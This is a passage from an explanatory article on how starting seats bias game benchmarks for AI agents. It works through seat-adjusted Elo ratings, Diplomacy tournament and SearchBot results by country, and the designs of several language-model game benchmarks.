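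Contests with more players tend to rely on random seating. Softmax uses it for Diplomacy, and in poker combines it with a replay. It plays two poker rounds from the same shuffled deck, rotating the players halfway around the table for the second, and everyone starts each round with the same number of chips. With two players, this is a complete swap. At a table of six, each player gets only two of the six sets of cards, their own and those of the player opposite. If those two sets are the best in the deal, the same two players benefit both times. The replay removes only part of the luck at larger tables, and the rest has to average out over many deals.

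Some poker benchmarks adjust for luck instead of replaying hands. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) has each agent play two-player poker against the same very strong program. It adjusts the results with AIVAT, a technique that estimates how much of each result came from the cards and from the random choices of players whose strategy is known. With this adjustment, the benchmark needs only about a tenth as many hands for the same precision.

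In tournaments for coding agents, the models write programs that play for them. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues had language models write poker bots for a six-player tournament and averaged the results over several trials. Averaging reduces the effect of chance, but it removes the effect of seating only if the bots change seats between trials.

A few tests neither swap nor randomise positions. In *Can a Large Language Model play chess?*, a program that makes random moves always plays White and the language model always plays Black. In the Diplomacy benchmark by Duffy and colleagues, the model being tested always plays France.

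### Mirrored maps

Designers can also make the positions equivalent, which removes the need to swap them. If the left half of a map mirrors the right, and both players have the same powers and move at the same time, neither side has an advantage. Maps for competitive StarCraft, a real-time strategy game, are usually symmetrical. But players can choose among three species with different units, so symmetrical terrain makes the two sides equal only if both players choose the same species.

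*Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2014) defines precisely when seats, which it calls slots, are equivalent. An environment is *symmetric* if all its teams are the same size and every agent can expect the same reward after any rearrangement that keeps teammates together. A tester then needs to try an agent in only one slot, because the others would give the same result. Few environments meet this standard, so the paper also defines weaker kinds of symmetry.

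| Kind of symmetry | What can change places without affecting results | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intra-team | agents within a team | three hunters with equal powers and equivalent starting places, chasing one prey |
| Partial inter-team | teams of equal size | two matching pairs of hunters, chasing one prey |
| Total inter-team | any two teams | two football teams that change ends, but keep their goalkeepers in goal |

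Full symmetry is hard to achieve in a free-for-all such as Diplomacy, because every player is a team of one and any reshuffling of the players must leave the game unchanged. Suppose a designer replaced the map of Europe with a ring of seven identical countries. No country would be better than another, and moving every player one place around the ring would change nothing. But other reshufflings would give players different neighbours, and an agent beside a ruthless opponent would probably do worse than one farther away. The ring therefore removes the seat effect but is not fully symmetric. Seven agents can sit around it in 720 different orders, and a fair tournament would still have to vary them.

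A map that looks symmetric may also favor one player. When two units try to enter the same square, the software might carry out one player's orders first. If one player starts near (0, 0) and the other near (9, 9), a language model that receives the map as coordinates may handle the small numbers better and so play better from the first position. A baseline in which identical agents play each other can reveal such flaws, but only those that affect the type of agent used.

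Mirrored maps also leave out situations that an experimenter may want to study. An agent that plays well from equal positions may be poor at defending a weak country or at persuading stronger neighbours to leave it alone. Swapping seats on an uneven map keeps these situations in the test and is still fair to the agents.

### When the second game is not a replay

A swap works only if the agents are the same in both games. People learn from the first game, and so do programs that keep a memory. Suppose A improves by *g* points between the two games while B stays the same. The average margin will then be A's original advantage, *d*, plus *g*/2. If A always plays North first, the estimate of North's advantage will also be too low by *g*/2. Having A start in South in half the pairs corrects the estimate for the seat, but A's learning still counts towards its score. Organisers can prevent this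 for programs by resetting them, as they did in the 2006 poker contest, but not for people. DORA's human opponents could play unlimited practice games against it before the official ones, which let them look for its weaknesses and makes its score more impressive.

Agents that recognise each other can carry grudges or alliances from one game to the next, so the result depends on the order of the games as well as the seats. Hiding the agents' names helps, but an agent that remembers earlier games may still recognise another by its writing style or usual opening moves.

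In Diplomacy, the names of the countries may also affect play. A language model's training data includes a lot of text about Germany and Russia, and the model may bargain differently depending on which one it plays. Every's remark that R1 changed personality with its country could reflect the name, the position on the map, or both. Rotating the agents through all seven countries gives each agent the same set of names and positions, but it cannot separate the two effects, because the name Turkey always comes with the same corner of the map.

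An experimenter could separate the effects of name and position by changing the names, so that the player in Turkey's corner is sometimes called Austria, or given a neutral name such as Blue. Seven versions of the map, with the names shifted by one place each time, would pair every name with every position once. But models may know standard openings for each country from books and websites, and changing the names could make that knowledge harder to use. A drop in performance might then come from this difficulty rather than from losing the name's associations.

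The main obstacle to swapping positions is often cost. In a full-press game, seven models write messages and orders every turn, and the 42-game schedule has to run several times to give precise results. Random seating works with any number of games, but in a short tournament an agent may never play some countries. An agent that plays 15 games, the number reported for o3's success in 2025, has a 57% chance of missing at least one of the seven. With 20 games the chance is still 30%.

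A good compromise is to play the 42-game schedule in blocks of seven, where the games in each block share a value of *a* and form a Latin square. An organiser who can run only 14 or 21 games can then pick two or three values of *a* at random. Each agent plays each country two or three times, and the neighbours vary more than in a simple rotation. If games crash or new models join halfway through, the schedule will no longer be balanced, and the organiser will have to correct the ratings statistically.

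## How do ratings correct for starting position?

A rating can be fair even when the schedule was not, as long as it allows for the seats each agent held. Chess needs only a simple allowance, because its one seat advantage is White's first move. To include this in the Elo formula, we add a fixed number of points, *s*, to White's rating:

White's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*W* + *s* − *B*)/400))

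where *W* and *B* are the ratings of the players with the white and black pieces. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, estimated White's advantage from 24,888 games played at the US Open chess tournaments between 2006 and 2019. When two players rated about 1500 meet and one of them wins, the winner is White 54.5% of the time. This makes *s* about 32 points, so someone who only breaks even with White against a group of opponents is probably slightly weaker than they are.

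Some rating systems use an allowance for starting position that is set by hand. The football ratings in *Predicting the 2026 FIFA World Cup with Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (2026) add 100 points to the home team's rating, which raises its expected score against an equally rated opponent to 64%. If the true advantage is smaller, the home team's expected score is too high, and a team that has played mostly at home will end up with too low a rating.

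A *seat-adjusted rating* avoids this by estimating the allowance from the same games as the ratings.

### Seven seats in one formula

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, extended this method to Diplomacy. Each player has a rating *r*, and each country has a seat term *b*, also in Elo points. A player's expected share of the score is proportional to

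10^((*r* + *b*)/400)

We get the share by dividing this number by the sum of all seven players' numbers. With two players, this gives the chess formula above.

The fit estimates the ratings and seat terms together. In one method, which Glickman describes for chess, the program starts with equal ratings and finds the seat terms that best explain the results. It then holds those terms fixed, finds the best-fitting ratings, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

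The table below lists the seven terms from the researchers' tournament. The last column gives the score the formula predicts for each player if all seven were rated equally.

| Country | Seat term (Elo) | Expected share among equals |
|---|---|---|
| France | +59 | 19.7% |
| Turkey | +27 | 16.4% |
| Germany | +18 | 15.6% |
| Russia | −16 | 12.8% |
| Italy | −21 | 12.4% |
| Austria | −24 | 12.2% |
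| England | −43 | 10.9% |

For France, 10^(59/400) is 1.40, and the seven countries' values add up to 7.13, so France's share is 1.40/7.13 = 19.7%. France's expected score is 1.8 times England's. The top three countries are in the same order as in Burton's silent email games, but England is last here, whereas it came fourth by wins in those games.

These terms greatly affect the rating a score produces. If two people each average 20% against opponents rated zero, the formula gives the one who always plays France a rating of about +3, which is ordinary, and the one who always plays England about +123.

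### The Diplodocus tournament

The tournament consisted of 200 games without messages. The 62 humans came from Diplomacy mailing lists and webDiplomacy, and ranged from beginners to experts. Every game had six humans and one bot. All the players were anonymous, and the humans knew that one of them was a bot but not which country it had. The organisers paid people by the hour instead of by results, to discourage collusion.

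Four bots played 50 games each. Diplodocus-High and Diplodocus-Low learned by playing against themselves while staying close to a model of human play, and High was pulled more strongly towards that model. BRBot was trained to do as well as possible against imitations of human players. DORA was self-taught.

Players had five minutes per turn. From the game year 1909, each game had a 20% chance of ending at the start of each year, rising to 40% from 1913, so nobody could plan a last-minute grab for centres. The contractor running the games mistakenly ended too many of the first 80 or so games early, which may have helped countries that grow quickly. Games without an outright winner were scored by sum of squares.

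The table shows the top six of the 43 participants who played at least five games, along with DORA.

| Rank by rating | Player | Rating | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diplodocus-High | 181 | 27% ± 4 | 50 |
| 2 | a human | 162 | 25% ± 6 | 13 |
| 3 | Diplodocus-Low | 152 | 26% ± 4 | 50 |
| 4 | a human | 138 | 22% ± 9 | 7 |
| 5 | a human | 136 | 22% ± 3 | 57 |
| 6 | BRBot | 119 | 23% ± 4 | 50 |
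| 32 | DORA | −20 | 13% ± 3 | 50 |

Diplodocus-High is rated 19 points above the second-placed human, but the seat term for France is 102 points higher than the one for England. If the human played France and Diplodocus-High played England in the same game, the human would have an 83-point advantage and should score about 1.6 times as much.

### Why the ranking changed

Diplodocus-Low had the second-highest average score among participants who played more than two games, but the third-highest rating. BRBot also had a lower rating than two humans whose average scores were a point below its own.

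The ratings correct for the strength of the opposition as well as for the country played, so the bots had not necessarily drawn better countries. The tournament's format gave bots and humans different opposition. Each bot played only against humans, while each human faced five other humans and a bot, usually a strong one.

We can estimate how much this mattered by supposing that typical human opponents had ratings of about 25, which roughly fits the bots' scores. In the formula, each of them counts for 10^(25/400) = 1.15, so a bot's six human opponents add up to 6.9. The four bots count for 2.0 on average, so a human's opponents, five humans and one bot, add up to 7.8. To get the same score as a bot, a human therefore needs to be about 20 rating points stronger.

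At scores around 25%, one percentage point corresponds to about 9 rating points. A human who averages one point less than a bot should therefore end up about 11 rating points above it. The second-placed human finished 10 points above Diplodocus-Low, so the difference in opposition could explain the whole swap.

The draw of countries could still have contributed to the change in ranking. If the draw was random, a player's average seat term would typically differ from zero by about 9 points after 13 games and 5 points after 50. That is enough to reverse a 10-point gap, but it could have favoured either player, so the change in ranking is not evidence that Diplodocus-Low had easier countries.

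### When agent and seat cannot be told apart

Suppose one agent plays France in every game and nobody else does. The formula uses only the sum of the agent's rating and France's seat term, so a rating of 100 with a seat term of 0 predicts the same results as a rating of 0 with a seat term of 100. More games of the same kind cannot separate the two.

The software may still print an answer. Bakhtin and colleagues assumed, before seeing any results, that ratings are spread around zero with a standard deviation of about 350 points. Such an assumption is called a *prior*. If the ratings have this kind of prior and the seat terms have none, the fit will give our France specialist a rating of exactly zero, however well it plays, and attribute all its success to France. As Plomecka and colleagues note about their own rating method, a prior produces a solution even when some groups of players have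 never met. A solution therefore doesn't prove that the games contain the necessary information.

In the France-only benchmark by Duffy and colleagues, every tested model plays France, so France's seat term cancels when we compare those models with one another, but not when we compare them with the copies of Devstral-Small in the other six seats.

Ratings can separate the effects of agents from the effects of seats if the agents' seat assignments overlap enough, even when no two agents ever swap seats. For example, suppose a third agent, C, joins the invented game in which the higher score wins.

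| North | South | North's margin |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | 40 |
| B | C | 40 |
| C | A | 10 |

The first two matches alone are not enough to separate skill from starting position. Their results would be the same if the seats were equal, A were 40 points better than B, and B were 40 better than C, or if the agents were equal and North were worth 40 points. Adding the third match's margin to the other two cancels out skill, because each agent's skill is added once and subtracted once. The total of 90 is therefore three times North's advantage, so North is worth 30 points, A is 10 points better than B, and B is 10 better than C.

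*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review of the family of statistical models that includes Elo, gives the general conditions. The games must link all the players, directly or through others. When the model includes other factors, such as seats, the pattern of games must also meet a second condition. In effect, no change in the ratings can be exactly equivalent to a change in the other terms. The first two matches above link all three agents but fail this second condition.

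An agent can be rated without playing every country. Someone who played only France in the Diplodocus tournament could still get a rating, because other people played both France and other countries, and their results show how much playing France helps or hurts. This assumes that playing France helps or hurts everyone equally.

### Few games and uncertain seat terms

Without a prior, an agent that won every game would get an infinite rating, because a higher rating would always fit its results better. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) deals with this problem, including in models with a home advantage, by penalising extreme values, which has the same effect as a prior.

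It matters most for players with few games. If we treat a player's score as a probability of winning, one game of Diplomacy fixes an average player's rating only to within about 500 points. After *n* games, the fit then moves the rating from zero towards the value suggested by the results by roughly this fraction:

350² / (350² + 500²/*n*)

The fit keeps 33% of the rating that a player's results suggest after one game, 77% after seven and 96% after 50. A player whose only game suggests a rating of 300 therefore gets about 100. Two people in the tournament had higher average scores than either version of Diplodocus, but one had played two games and the other only one, which is too few to call them the best players.

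The seat terms are uncertain too, and Bakhtin and colleagues report them without error margins. We can estimate the margins roughly from those on the players' average scores, which imply that one player's score typically varies by 20 to 25 percentage points from game to game. Over 200 games, a country's average would then have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, or roughly 20 Elo points. France's term is about three standard errors above zero and England's is about two below. The other five are all within one and a half standard errors of zero, so the tournament is weak evidence about whether, for example, Germany is a better seat than Russia.

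This uncertainty affects the ranking when agents have played different countries. If A has always played England and B has always played France, their comparison depends on the 102-point gap between the two seat terms, which has a standard error of about 30 points. A 40-point lead for A after the correction would be weak evidence that A is better, even if both had played thousands of games in other tournaments and we took only the seat terms from this one. If A and B had each played every country equally often, errors in the seat terms would largely cancel.

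The error margins on the ratings should therefore include the uncertainty in the fitted seat terms. One way to do this is the *bootstrap*, in which a computer draws 200 games at random from the 200 played, allowing repeats, and fits the ratings and seat terms again. After doing this hundreds of times, the analyst can count how often A ranks above B. The computer should draw whole games rather than individual scores, because one player's high score means lower scores for the others.

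The order at the top of the Diplodocus ranking would probably change often under this test. Diplodocus-High is 19 rating points ahead of the second-placed human, but the error margins on their average scores correspond to about 35 points for Diplodocus-High and 55 for the human. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore say that the results do not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans.

### A term for every agent in every seat

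Using a single term for France assumes that France helps every agent equally. Suppose an agent is 70 points better as France than as any other country. If it plays all seven countries equally often, this raises its rating by about 10 points, which fairly reflects its average strength. If it plays France in half its games, its rating rises by about 35. The shared term cannot remove the extra points, because it only measures how much France helps players in general.

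We can allow for this by adding an interaction term, *g*, for each pairing of agent and country:

10^((*r* + *b* + *g*)/400)

The values of *g* must average zero across the countries for each agent, and across the agents for each country. Otherwise, points could shift freely between *g* and the other two terms. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes an equivalent approach for sports that treats a team at home and the same team away as two separate competitors.

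The extended model needs far more data. For the 43 ranked participants, the simpler model estimates 48 independent numbers and the extended one estimates 300. Each bot played 50 games, or about seven per country. Diplodocus-High's overall average has a margin of ±4 percentage points, so the margin for its average as any one country would be about ±11. Reducing this to ±4 for every country would take around 350 games for that bot alone. Many of the humans played too few games to have tried all seven countries.

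A prior on the interaction terms makes the fit possible but cannot replace the missing games. Suppose the prior gives these terms a standard deviation of 30 points, and after seven games Diplodocus-High seems 100 points better as Turkey than its rating predicted. The fit would reduce those 100 points to less than 5. This caution is sensible, but it means the tournament could not reveal even quite a large advantage with one power.

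A simpler option is to allow only one kind of interaction. Glickman's chess model adds one parameter that lets White's advantage grow with the average strength of the two players. The model estimates that White wins 55.4% of decisive games between two players rated about 1850, compared with 54.5% at 1500. The evidence for this growth is weak, because the parameter's 95% interval runs from zero to twice the estimate. A separate measure of fit strongly favours including the parameter, but it also ranks a model with no advantage for White above one with a constant advantage. That second ranking is hard to believe because the games clearly show an advantage, so the measure may not be reliable here.

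### Seat terms in language-model leaderboards

Some leaderboards for language models omit seat terms. Plomecka and colleagues rate 39 models this way, but have each pair of models play in both orders from the same random starting conditions. If only one of the two games has been scheduled, the software keeps the other on its list. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) also omits a seat term and calculates ratings from finishing places.

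When models play each seat equally often, leaving out the seat term has little effect on their ratings. In Dark Hex, moving first adds about 82 points to a model's lead, and moving second subtracts the same amount. A model that is 200 points stronger than its opponent should therefore win 83.5% of games when it moves first and 66.4% when it moves second, or 74.9% overall. A rating system without a seat term would estimate its lead at 190 points instead of 200, but would still rank the two models in the same order.

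Werewolf is harder to balance because its roles differ so much. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) estimates a separate win rate for each model in each role, using 31,472 eight-player games between eight models. The four roles are werewolf, ordinary villager, Seer (who can learn one player's role each night) and Doctor (who can protect one player each night). The method compares two models only within the same role, so the role's general advantage cancels out. It then combines the comparisons, giving more weight to roles in which the models differ most. Separate win rates are closer to the extended model than to a single term per role, and the large number of games makes them practical to estimate.

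Ordinary Elo ratings put the eight models in the same order, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview first and GPT-5 mini last. This is expected, since roles were assigned at random and each model played enough games to get a similar mix. The separate estimates also show weaknesses in particular roles. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning did particularly badly as the Seer, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that they struggled to share what they had learned without attracting suspicion.

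*MINDGAMES* (2026), which describes another set of social games for language models, uses the simpler method of subtracting a model's average win rate across all roles from its win rate in one role. In Secret Mafia, models consistently won more often than their own average as mafia and tended to win less often as detective, doctor or villager. A model's higher win rate as mafia may therefore reflect the role more than the model.

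## What if an agent is good in some positions and poor in others?

A rating describes an agent's average strength, even when it corrects for starting position. Of two Diplomacy players with the same rating, one might do moderately well as every country while the other excels as England and struggles as Turkey. Testing the second player as only one country would mislead us about its strength. The program SearchBot may have been uneven in this way, and its makers published enough detail for us to check.

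### SearchBot, country by country

SearchBot uses a neural network, called the blueprint, that learned to predict human orders from 46,148 online games. On each turn, SearchBot uses the blueprint to list plausible orders for every country, then searches for a combination in which no country could gain much by changing its own orders. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, Gray, Lerer and colleagues had SearchBot play 116 anonymous games without messages against people on webDiplomacy, with a randomly chosen country each time. The ± figures below are standard errors.

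| Country | SearchBot's score | Human average | Difference | Games | Won / drew / lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 38.0% ± 10.1 | 12.6% | +25.4 | 16 | 4 / 6 / 6 |
| Germany | 36.8% ± 8.0 | 15.0% | +21.8 | 16 | 2 / 10 / 4 |
| Italy | 31.5% ± 10.5 | 11.6% | +19.9 | 14 | 3 / 5 / 6 |
| Austria | 31.4% ± 9.4 | 11.0% | +20.4 | 17 | 3 / 6 / 8 |
| France | 19.0% ± 6.2 | 16.9% | +2.1 | 19 | 1 / 8 / 10 |
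| Russia | 17.6% ± 7.6 | 14.8% | +2.8 | 18 | 2 / 4 / 12 |
| Turkey | 14.6% ± 7.0 | 18.2% | −3.6 | 16 | 1 / 4 / 11 |
| All games | 26.6% ± 3.2 | 14.3% | +12.3 | 116 | 16 / 43 / 57 |

SearchBot's overall score was nearly twice the human average, and it ranked 17th among 901 players of silent games on the site. It played some countries slightly more often than others, but weighting all seven countries equally raised its score only from 26.6% to 26.9%.

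If tested only as France, SearchBot would have appeared barely above human level, with a lead of 2.1 percentage points and a standard error of 6.2. Playing all 116 games as France would have reduced the standard error to about 2.5, still larger than the lead. SearchBot would have appeared slightly below the average person if tested only as Turkey, and at three times the human average if tested only as England.

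### Could the differences be luck?

Each country's score depends on only 14 to 19 games, so a single result can change it a lot. If SearchBot had won one of the 11 games it lost as Turkey, its score there would have risen by 6.3 points, from below the human average to above it.

Gray and colleagues did not test whether SearchBot's advantage varied by country, but we can do our own calculation from their table. Suppose its true advantage over people is the same everywhere. To estimate this shared advantage, we average the seven differences, weighting each by 1/(standard error)² so that the more precise ones count for more. The result is 9.4 points. We then add up how far each country's difference, *d*, is from that average:

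Q = Σ ((*d* − 9.4) / standard error)²

Turkey contributes ((−3.6 − 9.4)/7.0)² = 3.4, and the seven countries together give Q = 12.9. If the advantage were the same for every country, Q would average 6, one less than the number of countries, and would reach 12.9 about 4.5% of the time. This is suggestive but not strong evidence that SearchBot really was better in some seats than in others.

The result also depends on how we estimate the noise. SearchBot usually scored zero as Turkey, so its scores as Turkey varied little, which gives that country a small standard error and a large weight. If we instead assume that scores vary from game to game by the same amount for every country (about 34 percentage points, estimated from all the games), Q falls to 11.9 and the probability rises to about 7%.

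The human averages are also an imperfect baseline, because the researchers calculated them with the sum-of-squares score, while most of SearchBot's games split draws equally. SearchBot's overall score would have been 30.9% if all its games had used sum-of-squares scoring. The researchers did not publish this correction for each country, and it could be larger for some than for others.

The researchers also changed SearchBot during the three-month trial, fixing serious bugs, improving the algorithm and updating the model. Because they assigned countries at random, these changes did not systematically favour any country. But the table combines results from several versions of SearchBot, and some countries may by chance have had more games with the later ones.

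If the differences are partly real and partly luck, the best estimate for each country is between its own result and the average. A standard method gives a standard deviation of about 9 points for SearchBot's true advantage across countries, less than the 12 points in the table. It then moves each result towards the average, moving the least precise ones furthest. SearchBot's estimated advantage becomes 17 points as England, 5 as France and 2 as Turkey. On these figures, SearchBot probably played every country at least as well as the average person, and some much better.

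Gray and colleagues noticed that SearchBot did well as Austria, Germany and Italy, central countries that are thought to be hard for people because they require attention to the whole board. A program that considers all seven countries' orders at once might well have an advantage there. But the researchers suggested this explanation after seeing the results, and SearchBot's best country, England, is at the edge of the map. They also rightly warned that the sample was small. The expert who called SearchBot "rubbish at Italy" was commenting on one game, whereas over 14 games as Italy it scored nearly three times the human average.

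### Two experts against six copies

The researchers also invited the top two finishers at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to look for weaknesses in the programs. In each game, one expert faced six copies of the same program. Together, the experts played each country five times against SearchBot and five times against the blueprint alone.

| Experts' average score | Against the blueprint | Against SearchBot |
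|---|---|---|
| as France | 4.3% | 40% |
| as the other six countries | 25.5% | 0% |
| as all seven | 22.5% | 5.7% |

Over all seven countries, adding search made the program much harder to beat, even though the experts had more practice by the time they faced SearchBot. In a test using only France, search would have appeared to make the program much easier to beat.

The experts' 40% is equivalent to two wins in five games. If two wins fell at random among 35 games, both would be with the same country 12% of the time, so the result doesn't show that SearchBot was especially weak against France. A test with one seat and few games can therefore give the wrong ranking even if no agent is especially suited to any seat.

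### A benchmark where everyone plays France

In their 2025 benchmark, Duffy and colleagues had each model play only France, in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, because Diplomacy results vary so much from game to game. This design also kept costs down, although testing one model still cost between $15 and $250.

| Model | Score | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 | Qwen3-235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
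| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 | Command A | 32.8 ± 1.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 | GPT-4.1-nano | 32.3 ± 1.1 |
| o4-mini | 39.1 ± 2.6 | Qwen3-30B | 31.6 ± 1.3 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 39.0 ± 2.8 | Mistral-Small-3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 | Gemma-3-12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

The ± figures appear to be 95% margins, because treating them that way reproduces the reported p-value for o3 against Kimi-K2. If so, the six models on the left are clearly better than the bottom five on the right, at least when playing France against these opponents. The order within the top six could easily be due to chance.

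The gap between first and sixth is only 3.1 points. Even if more games as France settled the order, two models could rank the other way round when playing another country if one of them suited that country somewhat better.

The scoring makes the choice of France more important. A model's score is

years survived + centres held at the end + years left after an outright win

If years are counted from 1900, a model that survives to the end of the game in 1925 with ten centres gets 25 + 10 = 35 points, and one that wins in 1915 with 18 centres gets 25 + 18 + 10 = 53. Survival accounts for most of a typical score, and France is the easiest country to survive with. In the face-to-face games described earlier, France was eliminated 13% of the time and Austria 34%. The benchmark is therefore a poor test of which models can defend an exposed country.

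Another way to reduce the noise, besides fixing the country, would be to have every model play 21 games, three as each country. All the models would then get the same mix of strong and weak seats, so the differences between countries would cancel out when we compared the models' averages. This would take only one more game per model, and the ranking would cover the whole map. The averages might be somewhat noisier than with a fixed country, because some countries give more variable results. SearchBot's scores varied by about 27 percentage points from game to game as France and 40 as England.

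The benchmark's comparison of games with and without messages raises a similar problem. o3 led Kimi-K2 by 0.65 points with messages (p = 0.79) and by 3.1 without them (p = 0.021). To tell whether messages reduced o3's lead, we have to test the change in the lead. The p-values imply standard errors of about 2.4 and 1.3 points for the two leads. The change is 2.45 points, with a standard error of √(2.4² + 1.3²) ≈ 2.7, so it could also be chance. Duffy and colleagues' explanation, that o3's good relations with its neighbours held it back, is plausible, but these scores are not enough to show that messages reduced its lead.

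Changing seats can also make an agent's behaviour look inconsistent. Duffy and colleagues describe one game in which Kimi-K2 bullied a weak opponent and another in which it gave in to o3, and they attribute the difference to the opponents' strength. But Kimi-K2 played France in the first game and Turkey in the second, which may also have contributed, and two games are too few to tell how much.

### When the seat changes with the test

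*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divided Diplomacy's seven countries among two, three, four or five language models, and reported that performance fell as the number of models grew. But the tested model also had different countries in almost every setting. The last three columns show the centres each tested model held at the end of games without messages.

| Models playing | Tested model's countries | Starting centres | o1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4-turbo |
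|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Italy, Russia, Turkey | 10 | 27 | 22 | 16 |
| 3 | Russia, Turkey | 7 | 20 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | Russia | 4 | 17 | 15 | 7 |
| 5 | Germany | 3 | 15 | 1 | 0 |

Much of GPT-4o's decline from two models to four came from starting with fewer centres. It finished with seven fewer, but it had also started with six fewer, so its gain fell only from 12 to 11. Its moves succeeded 55% of the time in all three settings.

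GPT-4o collapsed when a fifth model joined, finishing with one centre. But the tested model also now played Germany instead of Russia, and o1-preview, one of the strongest models in the study, was now next door as France. We can't tell which change mattered, and each tested model played only one game in each setting. To isolate the effect of the number of players, the researchers could have given the tested model the same country throughout and divided the other six countries among more and more opponents.

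Another of the study's findings is more convincing because it held in different seats. When Yao and colleagues allowed messages, o1 finished with fewer centres in all four settings: 15 instead of 27, 10 instead of 20, 10 instead of 17, and 4 instead of 15. GPT-4o finished with more centres in three of the four. Four pairs of games are a small sample, but a peculiarity of one country is unlikely to explain o1's decline.

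### Choosing seats for a traitor

Welfare Diplomacy is a version of Diplomacy that rewards peace. Each winter, players receive a point for every centre they hold beyond the number of units they keep, so they benefit from disarming if their neighbours do too. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and each player tries to collect as many points as possible. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a player could exploit peaceful language models by betraying them. The "exploiter" played peacefully until the others had largely disarmed or three years had passed. It then switched to a program trained for conquest, and finally disarmed to collect points.

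How much an exploiter gains from treachery might depend on where it starts. When there was one exploiter, the researchers tried England, France, Germany, Italy and Turkey in turn, so that it always began with three centres. This ruled out Russia, which starts with four, but they did not explain why they also left out Austria, which starts with three. When there were two exploiters, they chose countries with no shared border, such as England and Turkey, because they expected neighbouring exploiters to interfere with each other.

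Countries that start with the same number of centres can still have unequal prospects, as the records of France and Italy show. Mukobi and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each exploiter's points with the average for the same country in five games where everyone used the peaceful model. If an exploiter earned 30 points as France and peaceful players averaged 22 as France, its gain would be 8. This removes France's usual advantage from the result. A correction is needed even under perfect cooperation, because 34 centres cannot be divided equally among seven players. In the researchers' ideal peaceful game, six countries get five centres each and Italy gets four.

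For single exploiters, they reported the largest gain among the five countries. This suits their question of whether anyone could gain from betrayal, but it does not measure the typical gain. It also tends to be too high, because there was only one exploiter game per country and the largest of five noisy results is often a lucky one. If the true gain were the same for every country, the largest of the five would exceed it on average by about 1.2 standard deviations of the noise. A list of all five gains would have shown whether betrayal helped every country or only one.

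### Better at one side of the game

Interactions are easier to study in games with two sides, because each agent needs to play only two roles. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) compared ten language models in 22 social games. One was The Resistance, in which hidden spies try to sabotage missions while the other players try to keep them off the teams. Each model played both sides equally often against every opponent and received a separate Elo rating for each side.

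| Model | Rating as the Resistance | Rating as the spies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 1296 | 1076 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 603 | 1050 |

GPT-5-mini was rated almost 700 points above Qwen2.5-3B as the Resistance, but the two were only 26 points apart as spies. Each rating comes from about 27 games, typically enough to estimate a near-average model's rating to within about 70 points. The gap as spies is therefore negligible, while the gap as the Resistance is far too large to be chance. GPT-5-mini did well as the Resistance because it kept spies off the teams it proposed. Averaging each model's two ratings would hide that nearly all of GPT-5-mini's advantage came from playing the Resistance.

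An interaction can also reverse a ranking. In *The Language of Bargaining* (2026), language models played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses. GPT-4o was hard to beat as the second player, but as the first player it won less often than the older GPT-3.5. In the study's buying and selling game, played in English, GPT-4o did far better than GPT-3.5 as the first player. A model's weakness in a role may therefore be specific to one game.

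### When one seat is enough

A fixed seat is the right choice if the agent will only work in that seat. A company that wants a program to buy supplies has little reason to test how well it sells. One seat can also be enough to check basic competence. Before their main Diplomacy experiments, Yao and colleagues had each model play France against six neighbours that never moved. o1-preview won in seven game years and GPT-4o in 16, but seven models had not won after 20. A model that can't conquer neighbours that never move is unlikely to do well against active ones, whichever country it plays.

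Fixed seats also work for comparing two versions of the same agent, such as a model with old and new instructions. The comparison is fair if both versions play the same seat against the same opponents, but an improvement in one seat may not carry over to others.

*The Shibboleth Effect* (2026) uses this design in simulated diplomacy. Each language model always plays the same fictional country, while the experimenters vary the language it works in. GPT-4o is always Tarsia, an assertive power based on Turkey, and Qwen3.6-plus is always Scythia, an opportunistic power based on Russia. This can show whether GPT-4o behaves differently as Tarsia when the language changes, but not whether it is more aggressive than Qwen3.6-plus, because the two never exchange countries. The paper acknowledges this limitation.

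### Measuring a profile

For any broader claim about skill, an experimenter should report a *profile*, meaning a separate result for each seat alongside the overall average. *MINDGAMES* recommends doing this for roles. The role measure described earlier removes the model's average but not the role's general advantage. To isolate the interaction, we have to remove both:

interaction = score in this seat − agent's average − seat's average + overall average

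In the invented example where A was especially suited to North, A scored 77 there. A's average was 55, North's was 65 and the overall average was 50, so the interaction is 77 − 55 − 65 + 50 = 7 points, which equals the bonus built into the example.

With real results, a *permutation test* can show whether the interactions are larger than chance would produce. For SearchBot, an analyst would subtract the human average for the country from the score in each of the 116 games, shuffle the country labels among the games, and recalculate Q. After thousands of shuffles, the share with a Q of at least 12.9 estimates how likely that much variation would be if the country made no difference to SearchBot's advantage. The test does not assume that scores follow a bell curve, which is useful when most games end in a score of zero. It requires the score from every game, so benchmark reports should include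 those as well as the averages.

Experimenters should choose the number of games per seat in advance, because otherwise they may be tempted to stop when an interesting pattern appears. If scores vary as much as SearchBot's did, it takes about 46 games per country, or 322 in all, to reduce the standard error for each country to 5 percentage points. With the 16 or 17 games per country that SearchBot played, the true difference between two countries would have to be about 33 points for an 80% chance of detecting it.

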